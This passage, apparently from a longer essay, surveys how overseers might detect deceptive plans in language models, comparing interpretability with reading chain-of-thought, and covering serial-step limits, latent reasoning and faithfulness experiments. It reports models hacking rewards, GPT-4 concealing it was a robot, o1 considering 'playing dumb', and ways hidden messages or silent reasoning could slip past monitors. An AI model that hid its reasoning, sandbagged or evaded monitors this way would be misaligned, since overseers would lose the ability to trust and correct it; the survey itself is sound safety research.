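*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more strictly, checking whether a neuron responded to all the text that mentioned a concept and to no other text, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts. Automation had made labels easy to produce, but someone still had to check which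 ones were right.

Superposition was part of the problem, since a neuron that takes part in many features has no single correct label. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* tried to separate the features first, using a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites the activations as an approximate sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large total strength, so that only a few features are active at once. The researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to understand than the neurons.

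This was real progress on the problem that Elhage and colleagues had studied in toy networks, but the model had only one layer. A list of features also does not show how the model uses them to reach an answer, so researchers still had to trace the circuits.

### A thousand tokens of reasoning against one token of output

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. That is roughly 750 words of English, which a person can read in about three minutes. Because all the tokens already exist, a second model can process the text in a single forward pass, and then needs one pass for each token of its verdict.

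As a rule of thumb, a transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The original model therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write its reasoning. A monitor with 10 billion weights would use about 2 × 10¹³ to read it, adding about a tenth to the total computation.

Wang and colleagues traced the main path behind a single token, "Mary", back through GPT-2 small in four rounds. Testing each of the 144 heads in every round would take up to 576 interventions per sentence. The example sentence has about 14 tokens, so one forward pass takes some 3 billion operations. Repeating all the interventions on 500 sentences would take at least 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is more than four times what the much larger model used to write its thousand tokens but still a trivial amount of computation for a research team.

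Reverse-engineering mainly required people's time. Wang and colleagues had no program that could work out what the attention heads were for, and they said they had skipped some of the checks they wanted for lack of time. An overseer can read the thousand tokens in three minutes, and doesn't need a new theory to read the next text.

Tracing the circuit explains more than reading the text does. It shows how the model chooses the name in every sentence of the same form, while reading shows only what the model wrote on the way to one answer. To explain the thousand tokens as thoroughly as "Mary", researchers would have to account for a thousand choices. Many of these would presumably share circuits, so the work would not be a thousand times as great, but nobody in 2023 could have done it with any budget. An overseer who only wants to know whether the model is planning to deceive someone doesn't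 need such an explanation if the plan is in the text.

### What stood between reading and reliable monitoring

A person can read 1,000 tokens of reasoning in three minutes. But if a system writes that much for each of a million answers a day, reading everything would take 50,000 hours, or the full working day of more than 6,000 people. A monitoring model could read the text instead, but if it raised a false alarm on just one answer in a thousand, people would still have 50 hours of reading to do each day.

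In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger acknowledged that no existing system could summarise the messages of thousands of models as reliably as his design required. Summarising adds another step where a warning could be lost, and his example allowed about one missed deceptive plan in a million.

Even establishing such a rate would be expensive. A monitor that misses a fraction *p* of deceptive plans has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of catching all of *n* independent plans. For *p* equal to one in a million, that chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about three million. To be 95% confident that the monitor met the standard, testers would therefore need it to catch every one of about three million realistic deceptive plans.

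Nobody had a collection like that. Roger suggested looking for ways to train classifiers from very few examples, perhaps by asking a language model to write simple detection rules. He still thought this easier than judging a system by its actions, because an overseer who reads a plan doesn't have to predict its effects on society.

Researchers could start reading a model's written reasoning with little effort, but making that reading dependable was an open research problem. Making interpretability dependable was also an open problem, and its researchers had to solve others before they could attempt any monitoring. They needed a way to separate features in large models, a way to trace circuits without months of labour, and some evidence that the features and circuits they found were related to deception. No study described here had tried to detect a deceptive plan in a model's activations.

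### What the low price bought

Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort, but it is of little use if the text is misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful answers to between 5% and 16% of pairs of realistic questions in three leading models, even though no one had planted a bias in the prompts. Misleading text is more dangerous because fluent reasoning is easy to believe, whereas an explanation of an attention head at least looks like a hypothesis that needs checking.

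Many researchers appear to have accepted the text at face value. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way of making models interpretable. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. Reading the text without checking it takes less work partly because it skips a step that interpretability researchers have to do.

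Interpretability research also produces methods and results that other researchers can reuse. Lieberum and colleagues intervened on Chinchilla with a technique that earlier researchers had developed on smaller models. The circuit in GPT-2 small is still useful as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) used the same task to study sparse features, because a one-token answer is easy to score and researchers can compare their findings with a known circuit. It would therefore be unfair to count all of Wang and colleagues' work as effort spent explaining how a model produces the single word "Mary".

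Researchers could reuse the methods on Chinchilla, but not the earlier explanation, so they had to work out what each new group of heads did. Prompts and monitoring models are also reusable, and anyone can try them on a new task the same afternoon.

In 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that alignment researchers had become too cynical about chains of thought and were therefore neglecting the advantages of reading them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares reading the text with other interpretability techniques. Whenever a model needs more serial steps than one forward pass can provide, the intermediate results have to pass through the tokens. An overseer can read those tokens in order, without untangling superposition. And because the model writes the text to do better on the task, having a readable version does not reduce performance.

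The post then describes a hypothetical tool that replaces one part of a network's forward pass without changing the network's behaviour, and prints an English sentence describing what that part is doing. Interpretability researchers would hail it as a breakthrough. They would keep using it even if editing the sentence sometimes failed to change the model's answer, because they already tolerate the same problem when they disable a component. Other components often compensate, as the spare heads did in GPT-2 small. Unlike the hypothetical tool, sparse autoencoders reproduce the original activations only approximately, and their features are often hard to interpret.

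This is a good argument against holding text to a standard that no other method meets, but it is less persuasive as a comparison of what the methods explain. The imaginary tool describes a computation inside the forward pass, whereas a real chain of thought shows only what the model wrote between passes. The tool's English is also guaranteed to be nearly always sensible and consistent with the output, but such text can still leave out the real reason for an answer.

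The post accepts that chains of thought omit things and sometimes "lie", and that training could give models an incentive to hide their reasoning. It still recommends reading them to see how much one can learn. Experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later gave this advice some support. They suggested that the text might contain enough information for monitoring even when it left things out.

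By then the text had become harder to get. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users, and nostalgebraist named the muted reaction to that decision as a main reason for writing the post. OpenAI could still read the chain of thought easily, but outsiders could not see it, just as they could not inspect the weights.

### The costs in 2025 and 2026

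Researchers soon applied sparse autoencoders to models much larger than the one-layer model. In 2024, Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. That was too many to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach of Bills and colleagues, using language models to write the explanations. Researchers could now look for features in a large commercial model, which had been impossible in 2022, but they had many more labels to check.

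Tracing how features interact also became faster. In work on Claude published in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams showing which features influenced one another and led to the model's output on a particular prompt. To draw one, researchers first train a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, then calculate how strongly each active feature in the substitute affected the others. The computer does most of the searching that Wang and colleagues had to do step by step.

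A person still has to make sense of the diagram. Anthropic said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that this took a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. That is much less than the months spent on earlier circuits, but still dozens of times longer than it takes to read a thousand tokens of reasoning. Anthropic also said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

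A more radical way to save labour is to have AI agents do the circuit analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows one reason it is hard to tell whether they can. GPT-5 could recite the main parts of a published circuit in GPT-2 small, including specific head numbers, though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be remembering it. To test agents properly, people must first find circuits that the agents have not read about.

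*Probes* avoid most of this work by explaining much less. A probe is a small classifier that developers train to recognise one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. The second network in Lanham's proposal, which tried to predict the answer before the model had finished reasoning, was a probe.

Running a probe also takes much less computation than monitoring text, which reverses the usual comparison. The largest Minerva model passed 18,432 numbers from layer to layer for each token, so a simple probe on one layer needs 18,432 weights, compared with the model's 540 billion. The probe adds about one thirty-millionth to the model's computation, whereas the monitor in the earlier example added a tenth. For a company that answers millions of questions a day, the savings could cover the cost of a lot of research.

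The saving depends on having a working probe, and training one takes labelled examples. Labelled examples of deceptive plans are as scarce as those Roger's text classifiers would need. When a probe flags a property, the result indicates that the property is present but not how the model arrived at it, so someone may well read the chain of thought to find out more.

Neel Nanda, whose list of uses for interpretability Segerie had criticised, came to expect less from the methods. In *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, the researcher Joshua Clymer suggested that sparse autoencoders did not seem to work especially well compared with simple baselines. Nanda agreed that this was a reasonable summary and added that there was some vague speculation about whether it would change.

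Nanda thought interpretability researchers should pick something they want to get good at and start with the "stupidest baselines", such as prompting the model, moving to more laborious methods only when the simple ones fail. Prompting had solved the last two problems his team tried. That is a small sample, and he did not say that either problem involved a model trying to hide something. Prompting seems most likely to fail when a model is deceptive, and under his rule researchers would then return to the more laborious methods.

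## Would a dangerous plan have to pass through the text?

Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort, but it only helps against deception if signs of the deception appear in the text. In 2023, Fabien Roger argued that signs of the most dangerous plans would have to appear there, because a language model cannot do enough reasoning in one forward pass to devise one. His argument depends on how transformers compute, so it does not require the model to be honest.

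*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* combines this claim with two others, that language models will be at the core of the first AGIs and that they will work through complex tasks in a human language. Roger gives a 20% chance that all three are true. If the claims were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 58%, so someone could think each claim more likely than not and still expect at least one to be false.

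Roger expected language models to be at the core because he saw no other kind of system that could both make plans for the real world and judge them. Vision systems are bad at this, and search programs like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, cannot do it outside a game. He thought a network trained end to end on many kinds of data would either produce its advanced plans by generating language or lose out to systems that did. But he pointed out that language models had not looked promising five years earlier, and that something else might overtake them within ten years.

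### At most one step per layer

Some tasks go faster with more helpers. A thousand people can find the tallest among them in ten rounds if they compare heights in pairs and the taller of each pair goes on to the next round. But a treasure hunt with a thousand clues takes a thousand steps however many people join in, because each clue gives the location of the next. Steps in a computation that must be done one after another like this are called *serial steps*.

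Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt at once. This parallelism makes transformers efficient to train, so Roger expected their successors to work the same way. But the layers have to run in order. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed for the same token or, through attention, for any earlier one, but it can't use what layer 6 computed. Every route from the input to the output therefore passes through at most *L* layers, where *L* is the number of layers in the network. A longer prompt adds more routes, but none is longer than *L* layers. If each layer counts as one step, a forward pass allows at most *L* serial steps.

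Writing tokens lets the model exceed this limit. Each new token enters the next pass at the first layer, so the computation can go through all the layers again. After *N* tokens, the longest route has about *N* × *L* steps. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so writing 1,000 tokens allows about 96,000 serial steps instead of 96.

This is an upper limit, since many tokens are words like "the" that add little to the reasoning. Roger supposed that one token in ten might carry a useful intermediate result. The 1,000 tokens would then provide 9,600 useful steps, still a hundred times as many as a single pass.

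### How many steps does a plan need?

Roger estimated how much thinking a dangerous plan would take by using people as a comparison. A neuron needs about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to think of a complex deceptive plan. Even 100 seconds allows 100,000 firings in a row. A model with 96 layers would have to write about 1,040 tokens to get that many steps, or about 10,400 if only one in ten is useful. The larger figure is roughly 7,800 words, in which an overseer could notice something.

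Future models may have more layers, but Roger expected none to have more than 2,000 before 2030, because training a much deeper model would take too much computation and data. He extrapolated from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, to a hypothetical model with 3,000 trillion weights. That size would make the best use of the computation in the "genome anchor", a rough estimate of the training AGI might need that starts from the information in the human genome. The hypothetical model has about 43,000 times as many weights as Chinchilla, and Roger assumed it would have 25 times as many layers, or 2,000.

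The pattern he extrapolated is weak. He got 1,820 layers when he fitted it to Google's PaLM models alone, and 1,270 when he combined several families of models. He called the extrapolation "highly speculative", because models with very different numbers of layers can perform about equally well. Developers could therefore build a much deeper model without breaking any known law, if they had a reason to.

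The ceiling matters less than it may seem to, because depth can weaken oversight long before it makes text unnecessary. By Roger's measure, a model with 2,000 layers would still be far too shallow to plan a takeover in one pass, since 2,000 steps correspond to two seconds of neurons firing. But it would need only 50 useful tokens to reach 100,000 steps, so the overseer has less to read as models get deeper.

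The comparison with people is a weaker part of the argument, because it shows how many steps a brain might use, which may be far more than the task requires. A person takes a second or two, or one to two thousand neuron firings, to add 36 and 59. Claude can add them in a single forward pass, and even the largest Minerva model had only 118 layers. If transformers could also plan in a tenth of the steps, 100,000 steps would become 10,000, and a model at Roger's ceiling would need five useful tokens. Roger acknowledged that a trained network might be more efficient than a brain and find an advanced plan in a few thousand steps. He suggested experiments with small networks and human subjects to find out how many layers and reasoning steps a creative plan needs.

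### What Roger no longer had to prove

The limit on serial steps allowed Roger to drop Lanham's demands for completeness and causal responsibility. He gave the example of ChatGPT answering "A" and then writing four paragraphs to explain why the answer is A. The explanation cannot have caused an answer the model had already given, so it fails Lanham's standard. Roger did not mind, because he was worried about harder questions than those a model can answer immediately.

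Under Lanham's standard, researchers need some assurance about the reasoning behind every answer, including easy ones, for which the model least needs the text. Roger instead needed a limit on what the model can do without writing, and assurance that the writing contains no hidden messages. Researchers can look for such a limit without tracing any circuits, by making the model answer hard questions immediately.

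However, the limit only means that *some* of the work must pass through the text. Suppose a 96-layer model's aim is to sabotage a research project. If it can compute that aim from scratch in 20 layers, it can do so in every forward pass and still have 76 layers left for choosing the next token. Its text could then contain a long, ordinary discussion of how to set up an experiment without ever giving the reason for choosing a setup that will fail.

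Roger's answer was that even the reasoning behind a single deceptive token was probably too long for one pass. The model would have to infer that it is in training, recognise that good behaviour now will preserve its goals, work out what good behaviour would be in this case, and choose a token accordingly. He acknowledged that training might build some deceptive strategies directly into the weights, which would shorten this reasoning.

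*But some AIs partly think in English*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related objection that deceptive thoughts can flow through the attention mechanism without showing up in the words. This is true, but attention has the same limit as the rest of the network. It carries information from earlier tokens to later ones only while moving up through the layers, so a thought that never becomes text can develop for at most *L* steps. The objection's strength depends on how much deception a model can fit into those steps.

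### Danger without much planning

A model might also do something terrible without a long plan. Roger imagined an AI that is extremely good at hacking but otherwise chooses its actions much as GPT-2 wrote a science-fiction story about an AI taking over. Each step of the story suggests the next, and the hacking skill lets the AI carry it out. Such a system would not need to compare strategies or anticipate its overseers' actions.

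He thought training was unlikely to accidentally produce the habits a model would need to take over. A takeover would require specific and unusual actions, such as hacking millions of devices at once or manipulating particular people. Training rewards a model for completing its tasks, but not for carrying out the first 1% of a takeover. It does reward simple habits of flattering the user, but he did not expect these to add up to a takeover. He also noted that no group of people has ever gained free control of humanity's future, which suggests that a successful sequence of actions is hard to find.

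This reply is reasonable for takeovers, but much less so for smaller disasters. An agent with permission to delete a company's records can do so with one command. The more authority people give to AI systems, the less planning it takes to cause serious harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included Roger, later conceded this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They thought that sabotage and escaping from a developer's control would probably take difficult reasoning, because both require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They left open whether the most serious harms in general require it, and expected that some dangerous actions would not, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes work.

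### Thoughts that never occur

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was the critic who told Lanham that people mostly drive species extinct as a side effect. Nine days after she published her proposal, he made the objection more general in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (August 2022). An AI that builds some enormous project may destroy what people need to live without ever considering them. Roger's argument does not address this, because none of the project's steps has to be about harming or deceiving anyone, however many there are and however many the AI writes down.

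Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, replied that people will be watching for an AI that is gaining power. If they miss it, he argued, the most obvious explanation is that the AI is keeping them from noticing, and to do that it has to think about what they will notice. He accepted that a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore people, much as someone building a house can ignore the ants on the site, but he thought this was a substantially less likely way for things to go wrong.

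Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on how powerful the AI would be, and he did not think it would have to be very powerful. He imagined himself in a dispute over some policy with a few dozen much less capable people. They might manage to organise a small protest, while he would find the one or two officials who make the decision and talk to them. He would not need to deceive the protesters, because nothing they did would affect the outcome.

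Shlegeris suggested asking the AI directly whether people would be happy with the results of its plan, every five minutes if necessary. A false answer would then probably be deliberate, and the AI would have to think about deception to give it. Wentworth doubted that the answer would mean anything. If someone asked GPT-3, it would predict the text that usually follows such a question on the internet. He imagined a colleague with interpretability tools confirming that the model was only predicting text, and a manager concluding that the answer could be trusted. Both would be right that the model was not trying to deceive them, but its answer would still have nothing to do with its plans.

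The objection therefore applies equally to reading internals and reading text. No tool can find a thought about killing people in the activations of a model that has never had one. Another commenter, Leo Gao, described a case where the two methods differ, in which the AI knows that its plan will kill people and does not care. It may never write this down, because the knowledge doesn't affect what it does next. That knowledge would still be somewhere in the network, and interpretability researchers could hope to find it. Reading the text has the advantage that it may give the overseer the plan in plain words. Someone else can then look for side effects that the model did not consider, although Wentworth's point was that people will not know which ones to look for.

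Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave what seems the best reply for systems that people can still switch off. Many of the easiest ways for a misaligned AI to get what it wants, such as asking people for more resources, would reveal that it is misaligned. If it passes over all of these for a more laborious plan that alarms no one, either it has considered what people would do, or training has given it habits that steer it away from alarming plans. Shah hoped that overseers would notice those habits forming, though he admitted they might not be clever enough to. His argument is much weaker for an AI that is already running on computers that nobody supervises.

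### Necessity and propensity

By 2025, developers were training models to write long chains of thought before answering, roughly as Roger had predicted. But they used reinforcement learning, which he had expected to make the text harder to read. These *reasoning models* differ from the models that Wei and colleagues prompted in 2022 in that their chain of thought is under no direct pressure to look good when training rewards only the final answer. Korbak and colleagues compared the chain of thought with a model's activations, which can also contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

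They gave two reasons why an overseer might find such an intention in the text. The first is *necessity*, meaning that the model cannot do the task without writing out some of its reasoning. This is Roger's argument, and they based it on the same fact about transformers, that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens. The second is *propensity*, meaning that the model tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

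Korbak and colleagues said that for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. Only the first claim follows from the architecture, because a model could in principle give its tokens entirely new meanings and still face the same limit on serial steps. The second claim rests on the observation that models learn from human writing and, so far, mostly keep using words the way people do.

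There is plenty of evidence that models often reveal their intentions. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models exploiting flaws in their training wrote "Let's hack", and one in which a model explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. *But some AIs partly think in English* mentions that when GPT-4 was trying to get a hired worker to solve a test meant to keep out robots, it wrote to itself that it should not reveal it was a robot. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak added that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

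Nobody knows how much of a model's written reasoning is necessary for the task and how much reflects only a propensity to write things down. A model hardly needs to write "Let's hack" to hack, so the phrase looks like propensity, and a model that learned to be more careful could leave it out. Korbak and colleagues therefore treated the two cases differently as evidence of safety. If a monitor finds nothing suspicious, that is very little evidence when the model could have done the task without writing and stronger evidence when it could not, though even then the incriminating part may have stayed in the activations.

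According to Nicholas Andresen's summary of a study that followed the training of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1, training did little damage to monitorability on average. But on some tasks where the models could get by with less reasoning, the text became shorter and monitorability fell. Andresen thought people should expect to see this first, and that the set of tasks for which reasoning is optional can only grow as models improve.

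Most tests of faithfulness cannot separate the two reasons either, because they use simple questions that a model may be able to answer without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues wanted researchers to give AI agents a chance to misbehave in simulated environments and count how often a monitor catches them. They also wanted researchers to test whether models can deliberately hide harmful reasoning without being trained to, and cited Emmons and colleagues (2025) as an example of both kinds of test. The most informative version would compare a harmful task that the model can do without written reasoning with a harder one that it cannot. If monitors catch the harder task much more often, even when the model is trying to avoid them, then necessity provides protection that propensity does not.

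### What models can do without writing

Whether a dangerous plan would have to pass through the text depends on how much a model can do in a forward pass, and the evidence on this is mixed. *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* describes an experiment in which models had to solve multi-step problems without writing the steps. Researchers probed the activations for the intermediate results and found hardly any. They suggested that the models might have seen enough similar problems to jump to an answer.

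*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, by researchers at Anthropic, reaches a different conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used an interpretable substitute for parts of the network, like the one behind attribution graphs, and found what appeared to be reasoning steps in the model's activations, although nobody had trained the model to write chains of thought. The two results concern different models and tasks, so they may both be right. A probe can also miss information that the network stores in a form the probe was not built to recognise. The safest approach is to assume that models can take some steps internally and to measure how many.

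One way to do this is to ask questions that require several facts in sequence. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Redwood Research tested models on two- and three-hop questions without letting them write anything before the answer. The models did better when the prompt repeated the problem.

That is surprising, since a longer prompt provides no extra serial steps. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, letting a model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning had hardly helped. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* discusses how tokens that contain no reasoning could still improve performance. They give the model more room to work in parallel, which may let it finish a step in fewer layers. If a step normally takes four layers and the extra room reduces that to three, a model with 96 layers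 can fit 32 steps into a forward pass instead of 24.

This means that nobody can tell from the number of layers how much hidden reasoning a model can do, and that measurements on one model may not apply to the next. A plan that needs more steps than the network has layers would still have to pass through the text. Connecting well-known facts in three hops is also much simpler than planning to deceive a developer over many weeks.

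A model could deliberately do badly on a test of what it can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 once wrote, "Perhaps the best approach is to play dumb". Researchers know about that case because o1 wrote it down, but a model that can play dumb without writing anything could make the limit on its hidden reasoning look lower than it is. To rule this out, researchers might have to train the model to do its best on such tests, or examine its activations after all.

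### Reasoning without tokens

Everything so far assumes that a model has to turn its thoughts into text before it can take more than *L* steps. Developers have a strong incentive to change this, because a token carries far less information than a model passes between its layers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits. The largest Minerva model passed 18,432 numbers from one layer to the next. At 16 bits per number, that is nearly 300,000 bits, or about 19,000 times as much as a token can hold.

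Roger argued that this narrow channel might be an advantage. Choosing a token forces the model to pick out the crucial information, discard the noise and commit to one line of reasoning. The model's notes also resemble the human text it learned from, so it needs almost no extra training to use them. A model that passed activations to itself would have to learn a new internal language, and training would reward it only if that language was already good enough to support thousands of steps of reasoning. He acknowledged that reinforcement learning with enough computation might overcome this obstacle.

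Researchers have since built models that reason this way, which is known as *latent reasoning* or, informally, "neuralese". Korbak and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2024) and Geiping and colleagues (2025) as examples. In one design, the model feeds the activations from its last layer straight back into the first, without choosing a token. A thousand rounds of this in a 96-layer model would provide the same 96,000 serial steps as before, with nothing for an overseer to read. In another design, the model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. Ten layers repeated 1,000 times would allow 10,000 steps per token, five times Roger's ceiling.

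Early results do not suggest that text has become useless for such models. A commenter on *On recent results in LLM latent reasoning* looked at the published GSM8K scores of a model that repeats its layers. It gained much more from writing a chain of thought than the ordinary models in the comparison did, and the gain was larger when it also did more latent reasoning. The commenter was wary of reading too much into this, but pointed out that even if a model can reason silently indefinitely, writing more tokens may be a better use of additional computation.

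That is encouraging for anyone who hopes developers will keep using text, but it does not restore Roger's argument, which required models to be *unable* to make a dangerous plan silently. If a model can take 10,000 silent steps, its better performance at school mathematics when it writes is evidence only of its propensity to write.

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much silent reasoning a design permits. Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as a token of readable text. For an ordinary transformer it is proportional to the number of layers, as in Roger's argument. For a model that feeds its activations back to itself, it also grows with the number of rounds. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes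 a specific standard for calculating it. A standard is useful because counting one step per layer is only a convention, and someone who counted the operations inside a layer separately would get a different total. A common measure would help developers decide whether to go ahead with a new design if its chain of thought cannot be monitored, a decision Korbak and colleagues wanted them to consider.

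Some researchers are trying to make models depend more on their written reasoning. Lanham had suggested doing this by giving a model fewer layers. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that small models with long chains of thought would struggle to compete, because training them to a given standard takes far more computation and because some tasks, such as recalling facts, gain little from being written out. The paper's method instead keeps all the layers but trains the model to stop early when the next token is easy to predict. At every fifth layer, a small added component gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, it skips the remaining processing and produces a token from what it has computed so far.

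They tried this on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers. At the setting they preferred, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens in its answers to 50 school-level problems. It usually stopped near the last layer, so it skipped an average of only 6.4% of the layers, or fewer than two. GPT-5 rated the coherence of its text at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the original model. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4% of the layers, but the rating fell to 1.1.

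These are preliminary results from the first of two planned stages of training, and they show only that the mechanism works. The researchers had not yet tested whether the model moved any of its reasoning into the text, and they worried that it might learn to write filler that looks like reasoning. Even if the model learns to put real reasoning in the text, it can still use all 28 layers on any difficult token. Stopping early therefore reduces the average amount of hidden computation but not the maximum, which is what Roger's argument depends on.

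## Does the text report what actually produced the answer?

Even a model that can plan only by writing may not write its real reasons. Lanham wanted overseers to rely on *authentic* reasoning, meaning text that is complete, straightforward and causally responsible for the answer. Text can read well even if it fails any one of these conditions.

A company might ask a model which of two job applicants to interview. The model writes a paragraph comparing their experience and picks the first. If the applicants' names also influenced the choice and the paragraph doesn't mention them, the reasoning is incomplete. If the model had settled on the first applicant before writing the paragraph, and would have picked them whatever it said, the reasoning did not cause the choice. The reasoning is not straightforward if it carries a hidden message. For example, the model might write "on balance" instead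 of "overall" as a note to itself that nobody is checking its work, and act on the note later, while the company's staff would see only an ordinary phrase.

In 2023, nobody could read a large model's real reasons out of its activations and compare them with its written reasoning, so researchers had to change the prompt or the written reasoning and see what happened to the answer. Three studies did this that year.

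### Influences the text leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning leaves out things that influenced its answer. The researchers added a *biasing feature* to the prompt, which pushed the model towards one option but was irrelevant to whether that option was right. In one version, every worked example had A as its correct answer. In another, the user suggested an answer. The researchers compared the model's answers with and without the biasing feature, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

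The two prompts are otherwise the same, so a consistent shift towards the planted answer must come from the feature. If the reasoning doesn't mention the feature, it has left out a cause, and the researchers can tell this without looking inside the network.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They report that Turpin's team used Anthropic's Claude 1.0, and that the pattern of As lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when the model wrote a chain of thought. The reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for the wrong answer. Turpin's team also found models justifying answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias. This is close to what went wrong in the company's choice of applicant.

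This kind of experiment detects only the influences that researchers think to introduce. It also doesn't show that the answer was independent of the written reasoning. A user's suggestion may have biased the reasoning, and the answer may then have followed from it. In that case, an overseer would be reading the steps that led to the answer but would see no sign of the suggestion that biased them.

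### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the text causes the answer. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion weights, trained with human feedback to act as an assistant. For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences, and answered after each one.

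One question stated that 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, then asked what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four televisions. The model multiplied 30% by 24% and correctly chose 7.2%.

To see whether the model needed its reasoning, the researchers cut off each chain before the first sentence, then after each later one, and asked for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer without any of the reasoning as it does with the full chain, the reasoning was probably *post hoc*, meaning that the model wrote it when the conclusion was already certain.

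They also had a second model add a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In the Huhulian question, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although the right answer was slightly closer to 6%. The question still said 24%, so the model had clearly followed its written reasoning.

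For each set of questions, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original reasoning remained, and measured the area above the curve. That area is roughly the fraction of cuts, or of inserted mistakes, that changed the answer.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
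| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic, from a Chinese civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
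| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing the whole chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on each of the last three sets. The scores don't simply follow how much the reasoning helps. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA comes second on both tests. On HellaSwag, the model relied somewhat on its reasoning even though the reasoning lowered its accuracy. The scores for mistakes are probably a little low, since up to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake.

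Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning carries hidden messages in its exact choice of words. A model that could not see the question reworded the first part of each chain of reasoning, and the original model then finished the chain and answered. Rewording should destroy such messages, so a model that relied on them should have become less accurate. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the question sets.

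This is reasonable evidence that the benefit of chain of thought in that model did not come from hidden messages, but weaker evidence that there were none. A hidden note reminding the model to deceive someone might not affect its score on elementary science questions, and a message could survive rewording if it was encoded in which facts the model mentioned.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not help either. The researchers tried every length, in steps of five dots, up to the longest chain the model had written for that question. Accuracy never rose, and on two question sets it fell slightly. Wei and colleagues had found much the same in 2022, on fewer tasks. The result counts against one kind of incompleteness, in which the model does useful work while writing that it does not write down. It may not hold for later models, some of which did better in Redwood Research's tests when the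 prompt repeated the problem.

Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one way the text could fail to report what produced the answer. They had no independent way to see the model's internal process, so they could not tell whether they had covered every possible failure or how much weight each test deserved. They also pointed out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. For example, someone who knows at once that 7 times 8 is 56 can still give a true account of why.

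### Large models and easy questions

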